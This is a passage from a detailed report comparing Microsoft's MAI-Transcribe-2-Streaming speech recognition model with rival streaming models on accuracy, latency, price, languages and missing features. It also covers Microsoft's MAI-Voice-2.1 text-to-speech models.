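| AssemblyAI U3 Realtime Pro | – | 4.46%, 0.47 s |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.7%, 0.06 s | 6.7%, 0.06 s |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.4%, 0.02 s | 7.4%, 0.02 s |
| Soniox Realtime | 11.9%, 0.06 s | –, 0.05 s |

Scribe v2 Realtime ranked second on final text, 0.05 percentage points behind Ink-2, but led on the earliest text by a wider margin. It also had the lowest error rate on AA-AgentTalk, the private recordings of people speaking to voice agents, with 2.8% for final text and 2.9% for the first partial.

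ElevenLabs' model did worse on the two public datasets, the European Parliament speeches and the earnings calls. Its error rate was 3.64% overall and 2.8% on AA-AgentTalk, which implies an average of about 4.5% on the other two. The best results on those datasets were 2.0%, from AssemblyAI, and 5.3%, from Cartesia, which average less than 3.7%. ElevenLabs' model was therefore better suited to voice agents than its overall score suggested.

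By October, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime still scored 3.6% at 0.14 seconds, but at least four models had overtaken it in accuracy. It had also fallen off the Pareto frontier for accuracy and speed. Microsoft's model is more accurate and 0.01 seconds faster, though that speed difference is too small to matter and a different internet connection could reverse it. Cartesia's Ink Preview is also more accurate than Scribe v2 Realtime, and its speed advantage is larger, at 0.03 seconds.

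Microsoft's model makes about 31% fewer errors than ElevenLabs'. It probably also leads on AA-AgentTalk, which tests speech directed at voice agents. If its error rate there had been as high as 2.8%, it would have needed an average of 2.2% on the public datasets to reach 2.5% overall, far lower than any model achieved on them in June.

#### Scribe v2 and Scribe v2 Realtime

ElevenLabs also has a batch model, Scribe v2, which is easy to confuse with Scribe v2 Realtime. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Scribe v2 led the test of complete recordings with an error rate of 2.3%. Developers can't use Scribe v2 on live calls, so the ElevenLabs figure to compare with Microsoft's 2.5% is Scribe v2 Realtime's 3.6%.

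Because both tests use the same recordings, they also give a rough idea of how much accuracy each company loses when it transcribes live speech:

| Company | Batch model | Streaming model | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.0% (MAI-Transcribe-2) | 2.5% | 25% |
| Google | 2.6% (Gemini 3.5 Transcribe) | 4.0% | 54% |
| ElevenLabs | 2.2% (Scribe v2, in June) | 3.6% | 64% |

Microsoft loses the least accuracy between its batch and streaming models. This may be partly because its streaming model is the newest of the three. The batch and streaming models may also differ in training, as well as in how much audio they can use.

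#### Price, languages and features

ElevenLabs charges 28% less, $6.50 per 1,000 minutes compared with Microsoft's $9.00. For English calls, a buyer would pay Microsoft more for fewer errors. The test doesn't measure accuracy in other languages, where the ranking could be different.

Microsoft's model covers 60 languages. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) lists more than 90 for ElevenLabs' newest voice-agent models, released on 20 October. Eleven Realtime is a complete voice agent that takes in speech and replies in one of more than 17,000 voices, so its language count may not apply to Scribe v2 Realtime. Mini is a cheaper version for everyday conversation, and Max is for work with several steps. With either one, developers no longer have to choose a speech-to-text model or work out how to connect it to the other parts.

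ElevenLabs is also developing models for particular industries. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes Scribe v3 Medical, which can distinguish the tuberculosis drug cycloserine from the immunosuppressant cyclosporine. Confusing the two would count as only one word error in AA-WER Streaming, but it could endanger a patient. ElevenLabs plans a financial model next, and says it will help businesses adapt its voice models using recordings of their own calls. Microsoft's streaming model doesn't accept a list of expected terms, so a hospital might reasonably check whether ElevenLabs' medical model works on live speech and, if it does, test that model first.

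### How much the lead is worth

Microsoft's model had an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.7% for Grok. That is one fewer error in every 500 words, or about three minutes and 20 seconds of continuous speech. The test's eight hours of audio contain roughly 70,000 words, so Microsoft's model made about 140 fewer errors than Grok. Because both scores are rounded, the real difference could be anywhere from 70 to 210 errors.

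The six earnings calls alone could produce a gap of that size. They count for a quarter of the score, so a difference of 0.8 percentage points on them, about 23 words per call, would be enough even if the two models did equally well on everything else. A different set of calls might put Grok first. The leads of 0.6 points over Ink Preview and Muse and 1.1 points over Scribe v2 Realtime are more likely to persist on similar English recordings.

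For a voice agent, the more useful number is how often it gets a whole request without a mistake. If errors were independent, the chance of an error-free turn of 20 words would be (1 − WER)²⁰:

| Model | Word error rate | Chance of no errors in 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 60% |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 58% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 48% |
| Flux | 7.4% | 21% |

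On this assumption, Microsoft's model would transcribe 12 more turns in every hundred perfectly than ElevenLabs'. Grok would be only two turns behind Microsoft.

Real errors cluster, for instance when a passing lorry drowns out several words in a row. A hundred turns of 20 words contain 50 errors at a rate of 2.5% and 72 at 3.6%. If those errors came in groups of five, they would affect 10 turns with Microsoft's model and about 14 with ElevenLabs'. Both models would then have far fewer turns with errors than the table shows, and the gap between them would shrink from 12 turns to about four.

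Many of the errors would also be harmless. Zhong and Bezzam found that models with similar word error rates can differ widely on exact values such as phone numbers. A 0.2-point lead in word error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether Microsoft's model or Grok will get more account numbers right. A company that depends on account numbers would learn more by testing both models on a few hundred of its own recordings.

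### Four latency figures between 0.1 and 0.13 seconds

Microsoft and Artificial Analysis have published four delays for the streaming model that look almost interchangeable:

| Figure | Published by | Timing starts | Timing stops | Internet delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little over 100 ms | Microsoft | when the model receives audio | when the first provisional words appear | not stated |
| about 128 ms | Microsoft | not stated | not stated | apparently excluded |
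| 0.12 s | Artificial Analysis | at the end of speech | when the next text of any kind arrives | included |
| 0.13 s | Artificial Analysis | at the end of speech | when the final text arrives | included |

The term "first partial" causes the most confusion. If a caller takes ten seconds to describe a missing parcel, Microsoft's claim is about a guess near the start of those ten seconds, while Artificial Analysis times the first text to arrive after the caller finishes.

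Microsoft AI's product page lists a time of about 128 milliseconds for "model inference". If this covers only computing time, as the label suggests, it is surprisingly close to Artificial Analysis's measurement, which rounds to 0.13 seconds and is therefore less than 135 milliseconds. If the two figures covered the same step, at most 7 milliseconds would remain for sending data over the internet, which is possible if the test program runs close to Microsoft's servers.

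Microsoft may instead have copied Artificial Analysis's unrounded result and labeled it imprecisely. The page uses the same label for its batch model's speed, an hour of audio in ten seconds, which measures how fast the model processes audio rather than how long one caller waits.

Artificial Analysis's figures are the best basis for comparing the model with its rivals at the end of a speaker's turn, because the firm measured every company's model itself.

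### What the model costs

Microsoft charges an introductory-offer price of $0.54 an hour until the end of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis converts this to $9.00 per 1,000 minutes, the same as Google's price and more than twice that of Cartesia's Ink-2. Le Fil IA gives hourly prices for xAI and Meta.

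| Model | Per hour | Per 1,000 minutes | Per million minutes | Five-minute call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | $0.54 | $9.00 | $9,000 | 4.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | about $0.54 | about $9.00 | about $9,000 | 4.5 cents |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | $0.39 | $6.50 | $6,500 | 3.3 cents |
| Flux | $0.39 | $6.50 | $6,500 | 3.3 cents |
| Ink-2 | about $0.24 | about $4.00 | about $4,000 | 2.0 cents |
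| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | $0.20 | $3.33 | $3,333 | 1.7 cents |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | $0.18 | $3.00 | $3,000 | 1.5 cents |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (batch) | $0.10 | $1.67 | $1,667 | 0.8 cents |

A million minutes of audio is 200,000 five-minute calls, or 150 million words at 150 words a minute of continuous speech. For that volume, Microsoft's model would cost $2,500 more than ElevenLabs and make about 1.65 million fewer errors, or 660 fewer for each extra dollar. It would cost $6,000 more than Muse and make 900,000 fewer errors, or 150 fewer per dollar. It would cost about $5,700 more than Grok and make 300,000 fewer errors, or roughly 50 fewer per dollar, and it would also deliver final text sooner.

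Whether that is good value depends on how much an error costs. Microsoft's model costs 3 cents more than Muse for a five-minute call. If a misunderstanding sends a caller to a human agent, and that costs $3, Microsoft's model would need to prevent one such transfer in every hundred calls to cover the difference. That is plausible for a company taking complicated orders, but less likely for one whose callers mostly ask about opening hours.

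An agent that can wait until the caller stops speaking could use MAI-Transcribe-2 for less than a fifth of the price, and the transcript might be more accurate. But the agent couldn't start work until the caller finished, and starting work mid-sentence saved more than a second in the hotel call.

In June, prices per 1,000 minutes ranged from $2 for Soniox, the least accurate service, to $17. Microsoft's price was high for October but within the range developers were already paying. Anyone budgeting for 2027 may want to ask Microsoft for its regular price first, because a return to a higher rate in January would make the model compare less favorably with every rival in the table.

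### Conflicting reports about the ranking

李 and Le Fil IA both report 38 ranked models, while a news brief from the Chinese site DoNews gives 28. The brief is labeled as AI-generated. Le Fil IA's article is also machine-written, but its count matches 李's separate report, so 38 is very probably right. Microsoft's position is the same with either count.

The change in Cartesia's Ink-2 results is harder to explain. In June, the model had an error rate of 3.66% at 0.09 seconds with an outside detector, but Le Fil IA's October figures are 4.0% and 0.07 seconds. A general change in scoring probably did not cause the difference, because ElevenLabs' reported score stayed the same to one decimal place. Cartesia may have changed its service to favour speed, or Artificial Analysis may have tested it with different settings.

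The new delay matches that of Ink-2's first partial in June, which had an error rate of 4.33%. The service may now confirm its text at about the time it used to send a provisional version. Ink-2 is on the Pareto frontier in both sets of figures, but its accuracy went from nearly matching the best models in June to well behind them in October.

A third conflict concerns Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR preview. In September, eWeek described it as a streaming model and reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2. It is odd that a Microsoft model could take first place for streaming a month later if Alibaba's model was already more accurate than all of Microsoft's.

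The ranking eWeek reported was for AA-WER, the test of complete recordings. Alibaba's model had an error rate of 1.7% on that test in early June. The best score in the new streaming test was 3.59% at the time, so the 1.7% can't have been a streaming result. Alibaba's model may well work on live audio, but its accuracy in the streaming test would have to be measured separately.

The ranking for complete recordings has also changed since then. *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company StepFun took first place on 22 September, also with 1.7%. StepFun's service offers the model for complete recordings, so it doesn't compete for first place in streaming.

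### The position in December

Microsoft AI's product page still ranks the streaming model first, with the October score of 2.5%. This is weak evidence of its rank in December, because the page doesn't date the ranking and a company has little reason to quickly remove a first-place claim. Grok lost its lead in less than two weeks, and rivals have had two months to respond to Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives the current order.

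Microsoft's model has at least one new competitor, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3, which Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* described on 1 December. This streaming model has an encoder that uses only past audio, an adjustable transcription delay, and a component that predicts whether the speaker has finished a turn. Mistral's earlier Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime had more than twice Microsoft's error rate on final text, so the new model would need a large improvement to take the lead.

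Artificial Analysis's test appears to be the only outside test of MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming so far. Mistral compared its new models with Microsoft's batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2, but not with the streaming model. On sentences read aloud in 45 languages, Mistral's larger batch model matched Microsoft's, and both beat OpenAI's GPT Transcribe, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. This is useful support for Microsoft's batch model because it comes from a competitor, but the streaming model could do worse in the same languages.

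The comparisons that Microsoft published in December also cover only complete recordings, so they include no new result for live speech. In them, MAI-Transcribe-2.5 ranks ahead of Scribe v3, ElevenLabs' successor to Scribe v2.

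## Languages, programming interface and missing features

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming ranked first in English, but Microsoft AI's product page gives no accuracy figures for the model's other 59 languages. The page has one list of languages and gives a count of 60 for both the batch and streaming models.

Coverage is strong in Europe and South Asia. The model supports 13 South Asian languages, from Assamese to Urdu, but only Afrikaans and Swahili from sub-Saharan Africa. It does not support Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic or Zulu. Its language list includes Bosnian but not Croatian or Serbian, although the three are so similar that the model may still transcribe much of the other two.

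### Detecting the language during a call

According to 新浪网, the model detects the language automatically, so the developer doesn't have to choose one in advance, and it keeps checking during the call in case the speaker switches languages.

The first second is the hardest because it contains only two or three words, and many words sound alike in several languages. Suppose a clinic on the Dutch side of the German border knows that 70% of its callers speak Dutch and 30% German. A detector can combine that knowledge with the sound of the call:

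P(language | audio) ∝ P(audio | language) × P(language)

If a caller says "Hallo", which both languages use, the odds stay at 70 to 30 in favour of Dutch. If the next words are "ich brauche" ("I need"), and a German speaker is 50 times as likely to make that sound, the scores become 0.3 × 50 = 15 for German and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for Dutch, so the probability of German rises to about 96%. A detector that has to consider 60 languages, with no data on who usually calls, starts with less information about which language to expect.

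Short answers may never provide enough evidence to identify the language. If a clinic's agent asks in English whether the caller has any allergies and the caller replies "nein", a model that assumes English may write "nine". The rest of the conversation would help if the model uses it, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed how the model detects languages.

"Mujhe dawa chahiye" ("I need medicine") is an everyday sentence in both Hindi and Urdu, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. A model that recognizes every word but writes them in the wrong script has a word error rate of 100%.

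In MAI-Transcribe-1.5, one of the batch models, developers can avoid these mistakes by setting an optional language code, which turns off language detection and forces recognition in a single language, according to Microsoft's documentation. A clinic whose callers all speak English should check whether the streaming model has the same setting.

#### Switching languages mid-sentence

A bilingual caller might say, "I need my Blutdrucktabletten before Friday", using the German word for blood pressure tablets. The model has to recognize one German word and then return to English. A detector that relies on the last two seconds of sound would react too slowly. It might still output English during "Blutdrucktabletten", then switch to German just as the caller says "before Friday".

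A model trained on mixed-language speech can work without a separate step to identify the language, because its decoder can output words from any of its languages at every step. A streaming model can also correct its provisional text once the rest of the sentence arrives.

eWeek reported in September that the batch model handles Hinglish and Spanglish, the everyday mixtures of English with Hindi and Spanish. Continuous detection suggests that the streaming model can follow such changes too, but its score in an English test doesn't show how well. Mixed speech is also awkward to score. If a Hindi speaker uses the English word "order", a transcript could reasonably have it in either Latin letters or Devanagari, and a simple word comparison would mark one of them wrong.

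### Why the FLEURS average doesn't carry over

The main multilingual evidence for MAI-Transcribe-2, the batch model, is its 5.2% average on FLEURS, a 102-language test that researchers mostly from Google published in 2022. The test uses about 2,000 English sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews. Professional translators put the sentences into the other languages, and native speakers read them aloud, which produced about 12 hours of speech per language. Because the sentences have the same meaning in every language, differences in subject matter have little effect on the comparison.

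According to its notes on MAI-Transcribe-2.5, Microsoft averages the word error rates of the recordings within each language, then averages the results across languages. A short recording therefore counts as much as a long one, whereas Artificial Analysis weights recordings by length. Icelandic also counts as much as Spanish, so it makes sense for a company to check the error rates for the languages its customers speak.

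Microsoft AI ran the September test without specifying the language, so the batch model's 5.2% includes any errors from language detection. But a batch model can use the whole sentence to identify the language, while the streaming model has to start transcribing before the sentence ends.

In Artificial Analysis's English test, Microsoft's streaming model made 25% more errors than its batch model. The same increase on FLEURS would raise the batch model's error rate from 5.2% to 6.5%. This is a rough estimate, because the increase could be larger for languages that have less training data or are closely related to another of the model's 60 languages. FLEURS also consists of translated sentences read aloud, so even a streaming score would be weak evidence of how accurately the model transcribes hesitant callers or people who mix languages.

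### Accents, dialects and speech impairments

An average can also hide large differences between speakers of the same language. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

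*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper added phrases nobody had said to about 1% of the study's recordings. This happened somewhat more often when the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. The researchers linked the added phrases to long pauses, which are common in aphasia.

Both studies came out before Microsoft's first MAI-Transcribe model, so they contain no results for the streaming model. The best evidence on accents is the streaming model's score in Artificial Analysis's test, half of which comes from recordings of speakers in 17 accent groups. The overall score can't show whether the model works well for every group. If the groups were equal in size, an error rate of 2% for 16 groups and 10% for the other would average about 2.5%.

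Microsoft reports that MAI-Transcribe-2.5, its newer batch model, had the lowest error rate of any model tested on WildASR, a synthetic dataset that separately tests noise, speakers' accents and demographics, and linguistic diversity. That is encouraging for recordings, but the test didn't include the streaming model.

In live conversation, an agent that treats a short silence as the end of a turn may interrupt people who stutter or need time to find a word, even if the speech-to-text model transcribes every word correctly.

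### Connecting to the model

Microsoft's developer guide, *Use MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming with the Realtime API*, gives the model's interface in its title. A realtime interface keeps a connection open so that audio and text can travel in both directions at once, whereas an ordinary web request sends one message and receives one answer, which suits a complete recording. Writing for Microsoft about OpenAI's transcription models on Azure, mrajguru (2025) says these connections can use WebSockets or WebRTC, which web browsers also use for video calls.

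Realtime services generally follow the same sequence. The message names below come from Microsoft's Voice Live API, a related interface for complete voice agents. The names and settings for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming may differ, and its own guide gives the exact ones.

1. **Open a session.** The clinic's software connects and proves its identity with a secret key. ElevenLabs also offers single-use tokens for software that runs on a customer's own device, where anyone could copy a permanent key.
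2. **Choose the settings.** A `session.update` message sets options such as how the service should detect the end of a turn.
3. **Send audio.** The software sends each new slice in an `input_audio_buffer.append` message. At 16,000 measurements a second and two bytes per measurement, a 20-millisecond slice holds 640 bytes.
4. **Receive partial text.** Provisional words arrive while the caller is still talking.
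5. **End the turn.** When the clinic's endpointing model decides that the caller has finished, the software sends `input_audio_buffer.commit`.
6. **Receive the final text.** The agent uses it to reply, and the session stays open for the next turn.

At the fourth step, the developer needs to know whether each message adds to the displayed text or replaces it. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* describes text arriving as "deltas", or additions. Microsoft's model revises its early output, so the clinic's software must be able to replace words already on the screen. Otherwise it could show both the early word and its correction, as in "nine nein".

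Some services can handle the fifth step automatically. ElevenLabs lets developers send the signal manually, have a voice activity detector send it, or use a model that predicts the end of the turn. For Azure's existing real-time service, Microsoft's *Native real-time multilingual transcription is now generally available, and faster* (2026) recommends that voice agents send the signal themselves to get the final text as soon as possible. Artificial Analysis's 0.13-second result also depends on such a signal, so it may not apply to developers who rely on automatic detection.

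Reports differ on whether the final text is more accurate than the first text after speech ends. 李 gave the same error rate for both, but 新浪网 gives 2.8% for the first and 2.5% for the final. If 新浪网's figures are right, waiting another hundredth of a second for the final text avoids about one error in nine.

### Availability, regions and limits

新浪网 reports that the streaming model and the two new voice models are available through Microsoft Foundry, but does not say whether they are in preview or generally available. This matters because Microsoft offers public previews without a service-level agreement (a contract that promises a certain level of reliability) and advises against using them in production.

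MAI-Transcribe-1 and 1.5 were in public preview when Microsoft wrote that documentation, and MAI-Transcribe-2.5 entered public preview in December, so a clinic should confirm the streaming model's status before routing patients' calls through it.

For the batch model, Microsoft AI lists six server regions: East US, West US, West US2, North Europe, Central India and Southeast Asia. Customers anywhere can use the model, and Microsoft routes their requests to one of the six. If the streaming model uses the same regions, a caller in São Paulo would be about 7,600 kilometres from the nearest servers. Light in optical fibre takes about 76 milliseconds to cover that distance and back, which would add to the 130-millisecond wait.

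The batch model accepts WAV, MP3 and FLAC files of up to 300 MB or two hours. These limits apply to uploaded files, so a developer planning a long live session needs to know the streaming interface's own limit and have a way to reconnect if the session ends early.

### What the missing features cost

Microsoft AI's product page marks diarization, word-level timestamps and contextual biasing (the page's name for keyword biasing) as unavailable in the streaming model. The batch model has all three.

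#### Diarization: a meeting with four people

Without speaker labels, a transcript doesn't show who agreed to a task. If four colleagues are discussing a contract and one asks, "Can you send it by Monday?" and another says "Yes", software that turns the transcript into a task list might assign the job to the wrong person.

If each person joins a video call from a separate device, the developer can transcribe each audio stream in its own session and label the text by device. This doesn't work when people share a microphone. Four sessions would cost $2.16 an hour at the introductory price, compared with $0.54 for one.

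A voice agent speaking with a single caller usually doesn't need diarization, because the software can already identify the audio it generated. Some rival models also lack the feature. Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime can't combine live transcription with speaker labels, according to Mistral's *Realtime*. Labelling speakers live is difficult because the number of speakers isn't known in advance, and the software may have only a second of a new voice to compare with the others.

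#### Word-level timestamps: subtitles

A subtitle file needs a start and end time for every line. The streaming model does not return a time for each word, so a program could time the lines only by when the text arrived. That is good enough for live captions, which viewers expect to lag slightly. In an edited film, every subtitle would be late, and the delay would vary from line to line.

In the sample output in Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Transcribe-2, the first speaker's "Gotcha." starts at 80 milliseconds and lasts 339, and the second speaker's "That makes sense." starts at 800. A subtitle program can use these timings to place both lines. Timings also let an editor click on a word and jump to that point in the recording.

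#### Keyword biasing: a clinic's drug names

A patient might ask the clinic for hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine, and the model might write "hydro laser in" because the name is rare. Giving the model a list of the clinic's medicines would make the correct spelling more likely. The list would help less if the model confused hydralazine with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, because both names would be on it.

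ElevenLabs' live interface accepts such a list and lets the software replace it during the session. Once a patient gives a name and date of birth, the clinic's software could load only that patient's medicines. If the patient's record included hydralazine but not hydroxyzine, the shorter list would help distinguish the two names.

With Microsoft's streaming model, a developer could instead give a list of the medicines on the patient's record to the language model that reads the transcript. The language model could probably work out that "hydro laser in" means hydralazine. But it might also replace a new medicine's name with a similar one from the list, so the agent should read the name back to the patient.

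### Running the batch model afterwards

The usual workaround is to record the live session's audio and then send the recording to MAI-Transcribe-2 or 2.5. The live text is used during the conversation, and the batch transcript becomes the permanent record, with speaker labels, word timings and correct spellings of listed terms. The second transcription adds $0.10 an hour and takes seconds.

Word-level timings and diarization may need extra settings. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, the MAI-Transcribe-2 page on a service that sells access to many companies' models, tells developers to request a detailed output format and word-level timings explicitly. Diarization has its own setting.

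The 300 MB file limit can also be a problem. An hour of uncompressed mono audio at 16,000 samples a second takes about 115 MB, so a two-hour meeting fits. Stereo audio at 48,000 samples a second reaches the limit after about 26 minutes, though compressing it as FLAC or MP3 would make the file smaller. A meeting of more than two hours has to be split into separate files, and "speaker 0" in one may be a different person in the next.

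The second transcript arrives too late to prevent mistakes during the call. If the agent has already ordered the wrong medicine, a correct transcript a minute later only helps staff notice the error.

### Microsoft's other real-time service

Microsoft also sells a multilingual real-time transcription service in Azure Speech that has two of the three missing features. The service became generally available on 10 November and can follow changes of language within a conversation, label speakers and use a phrase list.

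| | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Azure Speech's multilingual mode | MAI-Transcribe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text during speech | yes | yes | no |
| Coverage | 60 languages | 61 locales | 60 languages |
| Speaker labels | no | yes | yes |
| List of expected terms | no | up to 200 phrases | yes |
| Word-level timestamps | no | – | yes |
| Artificial Analysis word error rate, English | 2.5% (streaming test) | – | 2.0% (batch test) |

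A dash means that Microsoft's announcement gives no information. A locale is a regional form of a language, such as Mexican Spanish, so 61 locales may cover fewer than 61 languages. The phrase list is also limited to 3,200 characters in total, which allows an average of 16 characters per phrase if a clinic uses all 200 phrases.

Until November, the service ran a second, non-streaming recognition pass to improve each final result, and the application had to wait for it. A streaming model now does this work. Microsoft says final results typically arrive in around 100 milliseconds but doesn't say when that measurement starts. In the announcement, Microsoft calls the engine an "LLM Speech streaming model". It also offers its MAI-Transcribe batch models through an interface called LLM Speech, so the engine may belong to the same family, but the shared name doesn't prove it.

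For the clinic, general availability and a list of medicines could matter more than first place in an English ranking. The announcement gives no error rate, so the clinic would have to compare the two services on its own calls.

### Storage and use of customers' audio

In the privacy notice for its website demonstration, Microsoft AI promises to process audio only to make the transcript, and not to use a voice to identify anyone who isn't a public figure. Users must get consent before sharing another person's voice, leave out anything sensitive and use the demonstration only for personal purposes. A clinic therefore can't use the demonstration to test the model on real consultations.

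That notice doesn't cover developers who connect through Foundry. Their Azure contract governs what happens to the audio, and Microsoft applies supplemental terms to previews. Before sending patients' calls, the clinic needs to know whether Microsoft keeps the audio or text, for how long, whether employees can review it and whether Microsoft can use it for training. It should also ask where Microsoft processes the audio, since requests for the batch model are routed among regions on three continents.

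The batch workaround also has a privacy drawback. With streaming alone, the clinic could discard each slice of audio after sending it. To run the batch model afterwards, the clinic has to keep a recording of the whole call, at least until the second transcript is ready, and protect it like any other medical record.

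## MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash

A voice agent needs a text-to-speech model to speak its replies, and Microsoft released two alongside MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming. MAI-Voice-2.1 is for uses where fidelity matters more than speed, such as narration, and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash is for live conversation. Most of the figures below come from Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1*, the product page for both models.

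| | MAI-Voice-2.1 | MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Latency ("model inference") | about 550 ms | about 45 ms |
| Price per million characters | $22 | $15 |
| Price per hour of speech | $1.09 | $0.74 |
| Languages | 23 | 23 |
| Control over emotion | yes | yes |
| Voice cloning from a short clip | yes | yes |

The hourly prices assume the speaking rate in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, 150 words or about 825 characters a minute. At that rate, an hour of English speech is about 49,500 characters, so MAI-Voice-2.1 costs about $1.09 an hour at $22 per million characters.

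If an agent talks for two minutes of a five-minute call, its speech costs 2.5 cents with Flash or 3.6 cents with MAI-Voice-2.1, on top of 4.5 cents for live transcription. Microsoft charges per character of text, so a reply that the agent turns into audio early and then discards probably costs as much as one the caller hears.

According to 李, MAI-Voice-2.1 covers 26 locales and can keep the same voice across languages while using a natural local accent in each. A garage with English and Polish customers could give both groups the same assistant. But the streaming transcription model covers 60 languages, so an agent could transcribe at least 37 languages that these voices can't speak. The gap is especially wide in South Asia, where the transcription model covers 13 languages and the voice models cover only Hindi.

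### How text becomes speech

If the garage's language model writes, "Your car is ready, and the bill comes to £184.50," the text-to-speech system first has to work out how a person would read this aloud. It should read the price as "a hundred and eighty-four pounds fifty".

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) lists three inputs for MAI-Voice-2, the previous version: the text, an audio clip of the speaker and optional annotations, which can set the emotion. The model picks up the speaker's pitch, accent and manner from the clip. A developer can choose one of Microsoft's licensed voices or, with approval, supply a recording of someone else.

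Microsoft AI's product page doesn't describe the internal design of MAI-Voice-2.1, but many current models generate speech much as a language model generates text. A neural network predicts a series of audio tokens, each a compact code for a few hundredths of a second of sound. It bases each prediction on the text, the speaker's clip and the tokens so far. A second network then converts the tokens into a sound wave. MAI-Voice-2's output has 24,000 measurements a second, so a token that covered 40 milliseconds would become 960 measurements.

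The model generates the tokens in order, so the software can play "Your car" while the model is still working on the price.

### Why the first sound matters most

The garage's sentence takes about five seconds to say. One model might generate it in 25 pieces, taking 50 milliseconds for each, while another might generate the whole sentence faster but be unable to release any audio until it has finished.

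| | Piece by piece | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total generation time | 1,250 ms | 600 ms |
| Caller hears the first word | after 50 ms | after 600 ms |
| Caller hears the last word | after 5,050 ms | after 5,600 ms |

The first model takes twice as much computing time, but the caller hears everything 550 milliseconds sooner. The longer total time doesn't matter as long as each piece of audio is ready before the previous one finishes playing. Someone producing a ten-hour audiobook would prefer the second model, because no one is listening while the audio is being generated.

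Microsoft advertises that *MAI-Voice-1*, the first model in the family, can generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU. That figure measures total speed, so it is more useful to the audiobook producer than to the garage.

The 45- and 550-millisecond figures on the product page probably measure the time to the first piece of audio, since the time for a complete reply would depend on its length. A caller could easily notice the half-second difference. For comparison, the hotel example allowed 200 milliseconds for this step.

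As with the transcription model's latency, neither figure seems to include network delay. Microsoft served MAI-Voice-2 from only three regions, in the eastern United States, Sweden and Southeast Asia. If it still does, a business in Australia would wait much longer than 45 milliseconds.

Artificial Analysis uses a stricter measure, the time from sending the complete text until a listener would hear speech. If the first piece of audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but starts with 250 milliseconds of silence, the result is 350 milliseconds. A model with a very low inference time could still do badly on this test.

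### From MAI-Voice-1 to MAI-Voice-2.1

| Model | Release | Languages | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | August 2025, for developers in April 2026 | English only | $22 |
| MAI-Voice-2 | 2 June 2026 | 15 | $22 |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 23 July 2026 | 15 | $15 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | 1 October 2026 | 23 | $22 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | 1 October 2026 | 23 | $15 |

MAI-Voice-1 was one of Microsoft AI's first in-house models, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Microsoft AI launches first in-house models MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-1-preview* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Developers could use it in Foundry from April. TestingCatalog's *microsoft releases 3 new models on mai playground* listed its price that month as $22, the same as MAI-Voice-2.1's current price.

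MAI-Voice-2 was a bigger change. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) describes emotion tags such as "sad" and "whispered", a voice that stays stable through long recordings, and the ability to mix Hindi or Spanish with English in one sentence. Control over emotion was uneven, though, as Microsoft lists 18 styles for many of the ready-made voices but none for the Hungarian and Romanian ones. A company that wants a sympathetic voice in Hungarian would need to check whether version 2.1 has added styles for that language.

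MAI-Voice-2 was not meant for uses where low latency is critical, so Microsoft followed it with a Flash version. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* described the Flash version as twice as fast and 32% cheaper. It was already running in Dynamics 365 Contact Centre, whose customers include T-Mobile and easyJet. Microsoft reported that it cut GPU costs there by up to 89%. The evidence of use at scale is weaker for the October models.

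Version 2.1 added Czech, Danish, Finnish, Indonesian, Norwegian, Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese without raising either model's price. Developers who built on MAI-Voice-2-Flash have to switch models soon, because OpenRouter's *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* lists 31 December as the last day for requests, little more than five months after the model's release.

Microsoft AI does not appear to have released a successor to the October models, and its product page still presented them as the current versions at the end of November. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists MAI-Realtime-1, the speech-to-speech model, and MAI Decision 1.1 among the conference's less prominent releases, but neither is a text-to-speech model.

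### The claims of 55% faster and 60% cheaper

According to 李, Microsoft says that Flash's inference is 55% faster, without giving a baseline, and that its cost is about 60% lower than that of unnamed "comparable models".

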